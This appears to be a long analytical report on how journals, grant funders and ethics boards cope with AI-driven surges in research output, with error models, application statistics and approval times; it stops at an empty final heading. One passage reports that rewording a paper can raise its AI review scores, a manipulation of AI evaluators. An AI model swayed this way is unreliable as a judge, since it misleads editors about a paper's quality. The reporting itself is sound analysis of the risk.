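Journals ask several people to review a paper partly so that their mistakes cancel out. If all of them lean on the same AI, its mistakes don't cancel. *Fighting Fire with Fire* models this for a journal that shows every reviewer one official AI review. Each reviewer's final assessment is a weighted average of the reviewer's own opinion and the AI's, with weight w on the AI. With m reviewers, the expected squared error in the editor's estimate of the paper's quality is

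error = w² × (AI error) + (1 − w)² × (human error) / m

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first. In the article's example, a human review has an error of 1.43, so three reviewers without AI give the editor an error of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer and gives the other two 50 percent more time each, which reduces the error of each to 1.20. It also adds an AI review with an error of 2, worse than any of the human reviews. If the reviewers give the AI a weight of 20 percent, the total error is 0.463, slightly lower than before, with the same total human hours.

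However, this benefit is easily lost if reviewers give the AI too much or too little weight. At a weight of 50 percent, the error would rise to 0.65. In this example, the AI improves on three human reviewers only if its weight is between about 15 and 31 percent. With a better AI, whose error was 1.33, the range would widen to between 13 and 49 percent. A journal can't directly set how much weight its reviewers give a confident-sounding report.

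The model also assumes that the AI is as likely to overrate a paper as to underrate it. If AI reviews are too kind to weak papers in particular, as Sharma and colleagues found, the harm could be greater. *Fighting Fire with Fire* still favours an official AI review over secret use, because reviewers who privately consult similar models also share errors, and the journal can't measure those errors if it doesn't know about them.

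The advantage of official AI review would shrink if authors could easily manipulate it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviews are too similar to preserve the variety of human opinion, and that rewording a paper without changing the research can raise its AI scores. Good prose also sways human reviewers, but authors seldom know who those reviewers will be, while many authors could learn what a widely used model scores highly. AAAI's organisers kept their instructions to the AI secret to make manipulation harder.

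### Checking claims instead of imitating reviewers

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that much of this work has the wrong goal. Human reviewers have little time and often judge a paper by rough signs of quality, so an AI that learns to match their scores will learn to rely on the same signs. The paper proposes that AI should instead check a submission's claims and give reviewers evidence they can inspect.

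If a paper reports an improvement of half a percentage point on an image-recognition test, an AI that imitates reviewers might praise the novelty and ask for more citations. An AI that checks claims would rerun the experiment from different random starting points to see whether the improvement is larger than the variation between runs.

You and colleagues support their argument with a model. Let q be the share of claims that reviewers can properly check. It equals 1 while the load ratio for checking is at most 1, and falls as claims outrun checking capacity. Let r be the variance of the errors in unchecked judgments, divided by the variance in the papers' true value. The correlation between scores and true value is then

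ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

If r is 4 and reviewers can check half the claims, the correlation is 0.71. If they can check a quarter, it is 0.55. The formula probably overstates these correlations, because it treats each score as a blend of checking and impression, while the model's stated assumption is that reviewers check some papers and judge the others on impression. Under that assumption, (1 − q)² should be (1 − q), and the correlations would be 0.58 and 0.50.

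The model also covers authors, who divide their effort between doing sound work and making it look good. If checking becomes rare enough, or polishing easy enough, authors maximise their scores by putting no effort into soundness. You et al. call this collapse a mathematical inevitability if claims keep multiplying while checking capacity stays fixed. Like Naito's result about growing loads, this conclusion depends on capacity staying fixed, but AAAI and *Organization Science* both expanded theirs. The authors in the model also care only about their scores, while many real scientists want to be right.

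The practical proposals would make sense even if peer review doesn't collapse. An AI could match each claim in a paper to the evidence for it, run the code to look for common faults and repeat experiments to see how much the results vary. Journals could also audit a random sample of accepted papers, so authors would risk exposure if their results were fragile.

Some evidence suggests that AI is suited to this work. The AAAI system did best on evaluations and correctness, where it could run code. *Fighting Fire with Fire* cites a study in which AI agents reproduced published analyses with a high success rate when the data and code were accessible.

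Authors can also run such checks before they submit, which takes no reviewer time. Before the 2026 ICML deadline, ICML and Google offered authors a tool that gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, each within roughly half an hour. According to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), 35.4 percent of authors of theory papers in such pilots said the tool had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Reviewers might have missed some of those gaps, or spent hours finding them.

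### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to what You and colleagues want. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The part that checks the steps is small enough for experts to examine closely. The program rejects an invalid step whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

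Proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs, can settle cases that human referees cannot resolve. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was right but could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write a version that a proof assistant could check.

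AI has made such projects much faster. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, which would take a referee about six years to read at ten pages every working day. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked proof in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

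A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* says that dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

For results like these, a proof assistant can do the most laborious part of refereeing, checking that the argument is valid. People must still check that the formal statement means what its authors intended. By Fermat's theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the formal version accidentally included a condition that no numbers can meet, it would be trivially true and the proof assistant would accept a worthless proof. People must also check that the proof doesn't rest on an extra, unproved assumption.

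This is easy for Fermat's theorem, which takes one line to state. It is harder for the classification, which lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, each of which needs a correct formal definition. Even so, reading the definitions takes far less time than reading the 15,000 pages of proof.

A proof assistant also can't determine whether a theorem matters. Fermat's theorem and the classification were famous long before AI agents worked on them, so their importance was not in question. If a journal received thousands of new, computer-checked theorems, its editors could trust that they were all true but would still have to decide which were worth publishing. Respondents to the AAAI survey thought AI was poor at that kind of judgment. Computer-checked proofs would therefore let a mathematics journal handle considerably more papers, but not an unlimited number.

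Experimental science has no equivalent test, because the evidence for a finding lies partly outside the paper. You et al. make a related point by dividing the effort a check takes by how decisive it is. A difficult proof may take months to check, but the check settles the matter, whereas repeating a noisy experiment can take as long and still leave people unsure.

Suppose the university team with the kidney molecule reports that the molecule reduced inflammation in mice. An AI could recalculate the statistics, rerun the analysis and compare the result with earlier studies, and it might notice implausible numbers. But it could not establish from the paper that the team treated those mice, that it kept the treated and untreated animals in the same conditions, or that the molecule would work again elsewhere. Even a flawless analysis of the data in the 2020 hydroxychloroquine paper would have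 been as misleading as the paper itself. To confirm the kidney result, another laboratory would have to repeat the experiment with new mice.

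## Can research funders handle a surge of applications?

When applications surge, a funder with a fixed budget can still award as many grants as before, but applicants and reviewers spend more hours per grant awarded, and rushed reviewers may pick worse projects. The extra hours are much easier to estimate than any decline in the quality of the projects chosen.

### The rise in applications

Applications to 12 research funders around the world rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Research on Research Institute figures reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142 percent. In 2026 the fellowships received 21,627 applications, a record for any EU research scheme,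 according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, counted 16,355 applications in the 2017–18 financial year and 29,927 in 2024–25 (UKRI 2025). AI can't explain all of the increase, because the count begins five years before ChatGPT. Innovate UK, the branch of UKRI that funds businesses, received 53 percent of the 2024–25 applications, so the figures reflect demand from companies at least as much as from scientists. UKRI has since revised its method to exclude ineligible business applications and programmes it runs for other bodies. By the new count, applications rose 35 percent between 2019–20 and 2025–26, to 24,172.

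Applications to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, rose more suddenly. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. The 2026 round attracted 4,807 applications, and the 2027 round, which closed in October 2026, attracted 7,710.

AI may not have been the main reason for that jump. The ERC used to require a PhD between two and seven years old but now accepts researchers up to ten years past the doctorate, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). This doubled the range of eligible years, so applications would have doubled without AI if the newly eligible had applied as often as everyone else. They presumably applied less often, since new PhDs have short track records and researchers near the ten-year limit can choose the ERC's mid-career scheme instead.

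The ERC's Advanced Grants, for established researchers, are a useful comparison because those applicants have the same AI tools. Applications for them rose by only 3.9 percent in 2026, according to ERC (2026), after rising by about 31 percent in 2025. Applications to the mid-career scheme also rose by about a third in 2025 and then levelled off. The ERC had not yet widened its eligibility windows, so something else caused the 2025 rises, and AI is a plausible cause. The levelling off is not strong evidence against this, because ERC rules stop many unsuccessful applicants from reapplying the next year, so a surge in one year can reduce applications in the next.

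Researchers trying to leave the United States account for little of the earlier growth in Starting Grant applications. In the 2026 round, the number of applicants based in the US rose by 53, from 116 to 169, while total applications rose by 879 (ERC, 2026). Cuts to national research budgets may matter more, because they push European researchers to apply to EU schemes.

Postdoctoral applications to Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation rose by at least 20 percent in 2025, and Naddaf (2025) reported in *Nature* that the largest share of the increase came from India and China. AI may have made it easier for these applicants to write in English, as Kusumegi and colleagues suspected with preprints. Some of them might have gone to the US instead in earlier years.

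Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who carried out the study of 12 funders, say nobody can yet pinpoint how much of the rise is due to AI. AI very likely had some effect, given how many funders saw applications rise at once, but the ERC's 60 percent is a poor measure of that effect.

### What it costs to award a grant

A funder's success rate can fall without a surge in applications. UKRI decided on 28,177 applications in 2023–24 and 19,082 in 2025–26, yet its success rate fell from 27 to 19 percent because it cut awards from 7,606 to 3,567. UKRI's *Statistical Publication* links the cut to decisions to commit less money up front and to pause some funding calls, so faster reviewing would not have prevented it.

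UKRI also received about 5,000 more applications in 2025–26 than it decided on. Its queue could be growing, though the pauses and the timing of deadlines might also explain the difference.

Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose while the budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, enough for up to 373 grants instead of 421. The council received 7,710 applications, or about 21 for each grant, compared with 11 in the previous round.

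The effort behind each grant rises in the same proportion. If an application takes w days to write and r days to review, and a share s of applications succeed, then

effort per grant = (w + r) / s

Suppose an application takes 30 working days to write and two to review. The last column of the table shows the total working days for each grant. The 2025 success rate is from *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*.

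| Starting Grant round | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Applications per grant | Working days per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,928 | about 480 | 12.2% | 8.2 | 262 |
| 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% | 11.4 | 365 |
| 2027 | 7,710 | up to 373 | 4.8% | 20.7 | 661 |

On these assumptions, researchers would spend about three working years on applications and reviews for every five-year grant in the 2027 round. Most of the increase in time per grant since 2026 comes from the extra applications. If the ERC could still have afforded 421 grants, there would have been 18.3 applications for each.

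Some of this effort still has value, because a rejected applicant may have developed a good idea and can often submit a revised proposal elsewhere. The calculation also treats every review as equally long, but ERC panels reject many proposals at a first stage and interview only the remaining applicants.

AI reduces the time it takes to write an application. If it halved that time to 15 days, the total for the 2027 round would be 351 days per grant, slightly less than in 2026. But reviewers' work would still rise from 23 to 41 days per grant.

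Cheaper writing also gives people a reason to apply more often. Suppose researchers keep applying until the chance of success, multiplied by what a grant is worth to them in days of work (V), equals the time it takes to write an application. With G grants to award,

number of applications = G × V / w

If researchers as a group keep spending the same time on writing, halving the time each application takes doubles the number of applications, and reviewers have twice as much to read. Rees expects AI agents to reduce the effort of producing another application to zero, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). Under the same assumption, applications would then increase without limit, but there are only so many eligible researchers, and funders can limit how often each applies.

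Amanda Crowfoot, who heads the European University Association, thinks applying may no longer be worth the time and money if the success rate is below 5 percent. This seems right for universities as a whole, but for an individual researcher, a 4.8 percent chance of €1.5 million is worth about €73,000 in research funding on average. Many researchers will therefore keep applying even when they would all be better off if everyone applied less.

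### Choosing from a larger pile

More applications can improve a funder's choice, since the best 373 projects out of 7,710 should be better than the best 373 out of 4,807. Suppose the merit of applications follows a bell curve and panel scores have a correlation of 0.6 with merit. The winners will on average be 1.09 standard deviations better than the average application if the ERC funds the top 8.8 percent by score, and 1.25 better if it funds the top 4.8 percent.

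This modest gain disappears if the extra work makes reviewers less accurate and lowers the correlation to about 0.53, or if the additional applications are weak enough to pull down the average.

ERC reviewers have less time for each proposal. Each of the ERC's 91 panels used to handle between 50 and 150 proposals, and some now get more than 250, according to era.gv.at's *Open letter by ERC President Leptin explains stricter ERC application rules* (2026). Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, says the ERC has dropped the requirement to discuss every project in depth. Reviewers who worked through the 2025 surge told Science|Business that they felt the strain but were managing. The 2027 applications will considerably increase their workload.

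It has also become harder to tell applications apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that about 20 percent of proposals for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships used to score below the quality threshold of 70 percent, and only about 5 percent do now. At the old rate, reviewers would have 80 of every 100 applications left to compare. After a 142 percent rise, those 100 applications would become 242, and reviewers would have about 230 left to compare at the new rate.

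The proposals may really be better, but AI can also improve how a project sounds without improving the project. Rees thinks that AI has raised the standard of the weakest applications but not the best, which makes excellent ideas harder to pick out. The timing of the change in scores is consistent with AI being the cause, but the scores alone can't show whether it was.

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI-assisted proposals fare, using proposals that two large US research universities sent to NIH and to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most areas of science outside medicine. These data are unusually good for the purpose because funders normally keep rejected proposals confidential. The researchers estimated AI use from word frequencies in each abstract and compared proposals by the same investigator, so that differences in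 talent between investigators would not distort the result.

At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with low use. At NSF, there was no significant difference. Editors at *Organization Science* often rejected heavily AI-written papers quickly, but these results mean funders can't assume that AI-assisted applications will be bad enough for reviewers to do the same.

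Proposals with more AI use were more similar to projects that the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, high AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. To check whether AI was just making the language more uniform, Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite abstracts from 2021. This barely changed the abstracts' distinctiveness, so the ideas seem to have been more conventional.

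NIH grants with high AI use produced about 5 percent more papers in their first year or two, but not significantly more highly cited ones. None of this proves that AI caused the differences, since investigators might use AI for routine proposals and write more adventurous ones by hand. If AI helps people win NIH grants, the advantage will disappear once everybody uses it, because the budget stays the same, but the drift towards familiar ideas could remain.

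### Limits on applications

NIH responded to the surge by capping submissions. According to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, NIH has limited each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications a year since September 2025. The cap covers resubmissions and renewals but not training or conference grants.

The NIH said that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, according to 404 Media's *The NIH Is Capping Research Proposals Because It's Overwhelmed by AI Submissions*. The agency also said that few investigators averaged more than six a year. The cap therefore prevents extreme cases but has little effect on ordinary growth, since someone who used to submit two applications a year can still submit six. It also does not address growth in the number of applicants.

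In the same notice, NIH said it would not treat applications that AI had substantially developed as the applicants' original ideas. Rees calls such bans unenforceable because AI detectors produce many false positives.

In April 2026, the ERC announced that it would limit repeat applications by making many unsuccessful applicants wait two or three years to reapply, depending on their score, instead of one or two. Leptin argued that the ERC could not keep adding reviewers or fitting more proposals into panel meetings. Within days, more than 1,000 researchers had signed an open letter against the change. According to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026), they argued that longer waits would encourage safe proposals and hurt early-career researchers, and that many ERC-funded breakthroughs had needed several attempts.

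Less than two weeks after the announcement, the ERC withdrew most of the new restrictions. It kept the old rules for individual grants and widened the restrictions only for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups (ERC 2026). Applications for Starting Grants then rose by 60 percent. The withdrawn restrictions would have prevented some of this increase, but they would not have stopped first-time applicants, who probably included most of the recent PhDs whom the ERC had made eligible that same year.

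The open letter proposed that applicants first submit a two-page outline, and that panels invite only some of them to write a full proposal. This would save applicants and reviewers time, although AI can produce such outlines in bulk. The letter also asked for a budget increase of €500 million a year. If the ERC spent it all on Starting Grants, it could fund about 310 more of them at the 2027 average of about €1.6 million each. That would return the success rate to almost 9 percent, which no change to the reviewing could do.

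### Lotteries and applicants as reviewers

Some researchers propose a partial lottery. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) summarises a version in which reviewers shortlist the leading proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the shortlist. Panels would no longer need to argue over tiny differences between strong proposals, and the role of luck would at least be explicit.

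However, someone must still read every application to decide which ones enter the draw. The quality threshold must also exclude a good number of them. At the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, a draw among all proposals above the present threshold would be close to a pure lottery. If people only need a competent application to enter the draw, AI also gives them a reason to apply as often as the rules allow.

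Distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, addresses the shortage of reviewers more directly. If every proposal needs six reviews, each applicant does six, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications and each reviewer's workload stays the same. This may also deter people from submitting proposals they don't take seriously, since each submission requires them to review others.

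Asking applicants to review each other's proposals creates a conflict of interest, because they may mark down their competitors. They may also hand the reviews to an AI, as some conference reviewers have done. The total effort per grant still grows as the success rate falls, but applicants do more of the work.

UKRI is trying several of these ideas in a set of eight measures that began in October 2026, as part of a plan to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031 (UKRI, 2026). It will use distributed peer review for more of its large competitions, after trials that it calls promising. Its staff will test rejecting some applications without outside review, and it will interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. It also wants to limit more often how many applications each university may submit.

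Limits on how many applications each university can submit leave UKRI with fewer to assess, but universities must then hold their own competitions. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites an earlier review of UKRI's methods, which warned that universities may be less experienced at selection and make worse choices. The total work falls only if universities use a simpler selection process than UKRI would have.

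UKRI also plans larger and longer grants for research on government priorities. This should mean fewer competitions and therefore fewer applications. But with a fixed budget, larger grants also mean fewer awards, so success rates will rise only if applications fall faster than awards. Researchers who win long grants can skip the next few rounds, which would reduce applications, but those who lose have more reason to apply again.

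Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the team, its record and its continuing research, with AI helping to compare candidates. This would make polished prose less valuable. It could also favour people who already have grants, though Rees says funders should take career stage into account when judging a record.

### Letting AI choose

UKRI will also have AI assess past applications and compare its conclusions with people's decisions. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how this might turn out. It tested six AI models on 2,267 applications from four UKRI competitions held in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences.

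The applications were confidential, so the models had to run in a secure system with no internet connection, which ruled out commercial models such as ChatGPT. Thelwall and colleagues used small and medium-sized models that anyone can download, and had only the vision and approach sections of each application. The models tended to give every application a similar, generous score, so the researchers looked at how well the models ranked the applications.

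The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions. These are its correlations with the human scores, averaged over the four competitions:

| | Outside reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| AI and the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| AI and one person's score | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person's score and another's | 0.24 | 0.38 |

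The AI agreed with individual outside reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, mainly because the reviewers agreed so little. It agreed with panel members much less than they agreed with each other. The panel comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because panel members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would bring their scores closer together. Panel members also scored only the shortlisted applications, which are harder to rank.

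The AI would agree with outside reviewers about which of two applications was better between 57 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Larger, newer models that can see the whole application may well do better. But agreement with reviewers is only a rough guide, since nobody knows how good reviewers are at picking successful projects.

Averaging the scores of several models may not help much, because the models can share the same mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), Sandström and Thelwall tested AI scoring on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other, but only 0.22 with the reviewers' scores.

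Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI could replace one outside reviewer or help find the weakest proposals. The second use becomes riskier as the AI rejects more proposals. Suppose scores followed a bell curve and a funder used an AI with Gemma's accuracy to reject half of its applications. The funder would lose about 31 percent of the applications that human reviewers would have put in the top tenth. If the AI rejected only the lowest tenth, the funder would lose about 3.5 percent of those top applications, but people would still have to read the other nine-tenths of all applications.

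The Spanish foundation la Caixa reduces this risk by having people quickly check the proposals that its AI flags for rejection. CRANE, a cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, used AI to reject half the applications to a funding call without anyone reading them first, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (September 2026). By early October, after a backlash from academics, the network had promised to review all the applications again, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported.

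CRANE's tool may have been more accurate than Gemma, and the backlash doesn't show that its choices were bad. But the network still lost the time it had hoped to save. If applicants won't accept a rejection that no person has checked, a funder has to have people check rejections whether or not this makes the decisions more accurate.

### Private money

Researchers who can't get public grants may look for private money, but charities that hold open competitions face the same surge. The medical charity Wellcome was one of the 12 funders in Rees and Wilsdon's study.

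Companies can avoid grant review by choosing projects themselves. Axiom Math and Anthropic produced their computer-checked proofs with their own staff and AI agents, so no grant panel had to rank the work against thousands of other proposals. This approach suits mathematics, computer science and AI research, where the main costs are salaries and computing. Universities relying on public money would struggle to compete. When the UK gave £60 million to AI labs at Oxford and University College London in 2026, it recognised that it could not match the cash and computing power of big technology companies, according to *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026).

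Private money can also pay for drug development once a product looks profitable. A company might fund work on how the kidney molecule reduces inflammation if the answer would help it decide whether to start trials. It would have less reason to fund a general study of why kidneys become inflamed, because its competitors could use the results too. Much of basic biology is in the same position, as are ecology and the humanities. An AI could help an ecologist design a ten-year forest study in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to pay for the fieldwork.

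## Would ethics boards hold up research on people and animals?

Ethics boards would probably not hold up most AI-accelerated research. They usually approve a study within weeks or a few months, and there is no sign yet that AI has greatly increased the number of applications they receive. That could change if AI leads to many more studies on people, because most boards depend on volunteers.

### What the boards check

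In the United States, an ethics board for research on people is called an institutional review board. The country has about 2,300, most at universities, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors. Federal rules require their approval for most government-funded research on people and for trials of FDA-regulated products, whoever funds them. Some privately funded work, such as research on new surgical techniques, can fall outside these rules.

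A board looks at the risks, at what participants will be told, and at whether researchers are picking people just because they are easy to recruit or manipulate. It can approve the study plan (the protocol), ask for changes, or refuse approval.

The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. Some research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt, though someone other than the researcher should confirm this. A study with minimal risk, no greater than that of daily life or a routine check-up, may qualify for expedited review by one experienced board member. Riskier studies and trials of new drugs go to the full board. A majority of its members must meet, including at least one non-scientist, and they must review the study again at least once a year. The first trial of the kidney molecule would need full-board review.

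Separate committees, which include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution, review research on animals. They ask whether the experiment needs animals, whether it uses more than necessary and how the researchers will limit pain. One approval can cover a series of experiments for up to three years, so a team already approved to test one molecule in mice might need only an amendment to test a similar one. Testing a hundred candidate molecules would therefore not necessarily require a hundred full reviews, though each test would still take mice, cages and weeks of work.

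### How long approval takes

Several American institutions publish their approval times. The table uses Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025) and the *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* from Mount Sinai, a medical school in New York. The last row gives medians for accredited organisations, which Indiana University quotes as a benchmark for its own board.

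| Median days from submission to decision | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Michigan, medical boards, year to June 2025 | 57 | 27 | 14 |
| Michigan, health and behavioural sciences, same year | 55 | 33 | 10.5 |
| Mount Sinai, 2025 | 73 | 45 | – |
| Accredited organisations, 2022 | 42 | 18 | 10 |

The Michigan figures are averages of quarterly medians. Boston's full-board figure covers only nine studies, one of which took 109 days.

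These times include the days researchers spend answering the board's questions, which can make up much of the total. At Mount Sinai, the median full-board study spent 40 days with the ethics office and 33 with the study team, the sponsor or other reviewers. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) found a median of 98 days in 2019, of which the committees accounted for 50. Researchers at a Mozambican university hospital took 36 days on average to answer the board's comments, and the board then needed only three to give final approval, according to *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)*. In Boston, however, researchers typically held a full-board application for only one day.

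Research ethics committees across Britain decided on 3,990 studies in 2025, taking a median of 29 days for commercial studies and 28 for others, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). Both times were slightly shorter than in 2018.

This overstates Britain's speed compared with Michigan, where review appears to take about twice as long. The Health Research Authority's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* (2026) explains that, for drug trials, the official clock stopped while applicants answered the committee's questions, and that they could take as long as they liked. Since April 2026 the whole process has had a limit of 107 days: 7 to validate the application, 30 to assess it, 60 (more than half the total) for the sponsor to answer questions, and 10 to assess the answers.

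British researchers wait for more than ethics review. Full approval in England and Wales, which adds checks on governance and legal compliance, took a median of 73 days for commercial studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). Even after approval, only 58 percent of studies opened to recruitment within 60 days, against a target of 90 percent, according to the September 2025 figures in *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators*.

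### What sets a board's capacity

University and hospital boards rely mostly on unpaid members, and Britain's national system on nearly 1,000 volunteers.

Protocols also have to wait for the board to meet. If a board meets once a month, a protocol that arrives at a random time waits about 15 days on average for the next meeting, even if nothing else is on the agenda. If it meets weekly, the average wait is three or four days. Replacing one long monthly meeting with four short ones would cut turnaround time by more than a week, even if the board reviewed no more protocols than before.

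Approval time also depends on the number of staff who prepare applications. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and when a trial needed extra reviews, such as of biosafety or of who would pay for patients' care. At two campuses, half of the trials needed at least three such reviews, and the median time to approval was 85 days. At the other three, only 15 percent did, and the median was 58 days.

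The median time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, but part of this improvement may not be real. Caligiuri and colleagues included only trials approved by the end of 2014, so slow trials submitted later in the year dropped out of the data. This makes it harder to tell whether boards can speed up a lot just by tracking their own performance.

Money can buy more review capacity. Independent boards can use their fees to pay members, and they often meet at least weekly. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions reported about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to establish the size of the gap, but drug developers seem to value the speed. Independent boards' share of US drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. Advarra, one of the largest companies, says in *Advancing Patient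 Impact Through IRB Expertise, Collaboration, and Purpose-Driven Work* that it reviews more than 36,000 new US site submissions a year and reaches a first decision on protocols in five days on average.

A board paid by the people it oversees may approve studies too easily. In 2009, GAO reported that one of three independent boards it had tested approved a protocol for a medical device that did not exist. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by Swissinfo, that WCG, Advarra's main competitor, had approved trials for one of its own owners. It is hard to say whether independent boards protect participants less well overall, because the responsible US agencies have never assessed how well any board protects them.

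Boards can also work much faster in an emergency. Dutch committees decided on COVID-19 studies in a median of 10.5 days by setting up small subcommittees, meeting online and accepting some documents late. Of 21 committee representatives, 19 thought the quality of review was as good as usual, though four said they had been less strict. US boards handled the vast majority of early COVID-19 protocols through the exempt and expedited routes, according to *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*.

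However, the Dutch figure covers only 28 studies, which went to the front of the queue when the pandemic had halted much other research. About a quarter of the representatives thought other studies had waited longer as a result. Boards couldn't give every study priority if AI increased applications in all fields.

### One review for many hospitals

A trial at 20 hospitals may need 20 ethics reviews of the same protocol. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked such reviews for an observational study of brain injury. The median hospital waited 114 days for approval to start, and waits ranged from 1 to 535 days.

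Letting a single board review a multi-site study for every hospital involved should free a lot of reviewer time. Since 2018, NIH has expected this of the multi-site studies it funds, and the US health department has required it for most such research since 2020. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed a similar rule for the trials it regulates. In July 2026 it was still only a possible future rule, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking can take more than a year.

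The effect on delays is less clear. At Mount Sinai, studies that relied on an outside board took a median of 82 days in 2025, compared with 73 days for a full review by Mount Sinai's own board. Just confirming that the outside board would be in charge took a median of 34 days. The two groups may contain different kinds of studies, so this doesn't show that the same study would have been faster with a local review. *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* reports interviews in which some research staff thought single review had sped things up, while others described delays because there was no standard process for it.

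In the European study, central approval took a median of 138 days and local approval 50. The median was 98 days where the central board's approval covered the whole country, but 189 where other hospitals still carried out extensive reviews of their own. A single-board rule may therefore raise throughput before it shortens anyone's wait, and it will do neither if hospitals keep repeating the review.

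### Is AI producing more protocols?

There is no good evidence that AI is increasing the number of applications to ethics boards. The number of studies that British ethics committees decided on fell by 27 percent between 2018 and 2024, then rose by 3 percent in 2025. The Health Research Authority attributes the decline partly to a shift towards fewer, larger studies and partly to changes in student research. At Mount Sinai, applications for new studies fell from 1,224 in 2024 to 1,158 in 2025. These are only two systems, and the figures don't cover most of 2026, when arXiv's submissions grew fastest. Still, journals and funders were already reporting steep rises in submissions in 2025.

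AI makes ethics applications easier to write. The University of Queensland's *Guide for AI use in UQ Ethics Applications* (2026), for example, allows researchers to draft consent forms with it. But running an approved study takes money, staff and participants. A researcher can send out ten AI-written grant proposals in the hope of winning one, but has little reason to seek ethics approval for ten trials without the means to run them. Funders' fixed budgets therefore help limit the increase in applications to ethics boards.

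Much AI-driven research, such as proofs and simulations, won't need to go to an ethics board. Even a study of how well language models know medical guidelines can be exempt, as a board decided for *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*. Online experiments and analyses of patient records could multiply quickly because AI can reduce the work of design and analysis, but many would qualify for the lighter routes.

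New drug trials and other risky studies would add the most work per study, and some of that work comes after the initial review. Mount Sinai's board received 9,363 submissions in 2025, and only 12 percent were for new studies. The rest were mainly modifications and continuing reviews, about two a year for each active study. If applications for new studies doubled, total submissions would at first rise by only about 12 percent. But if the increase lasted, follow-up work would grow as active studies accumulated, until the total had roughly doubled.

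### Can AI help the boards?

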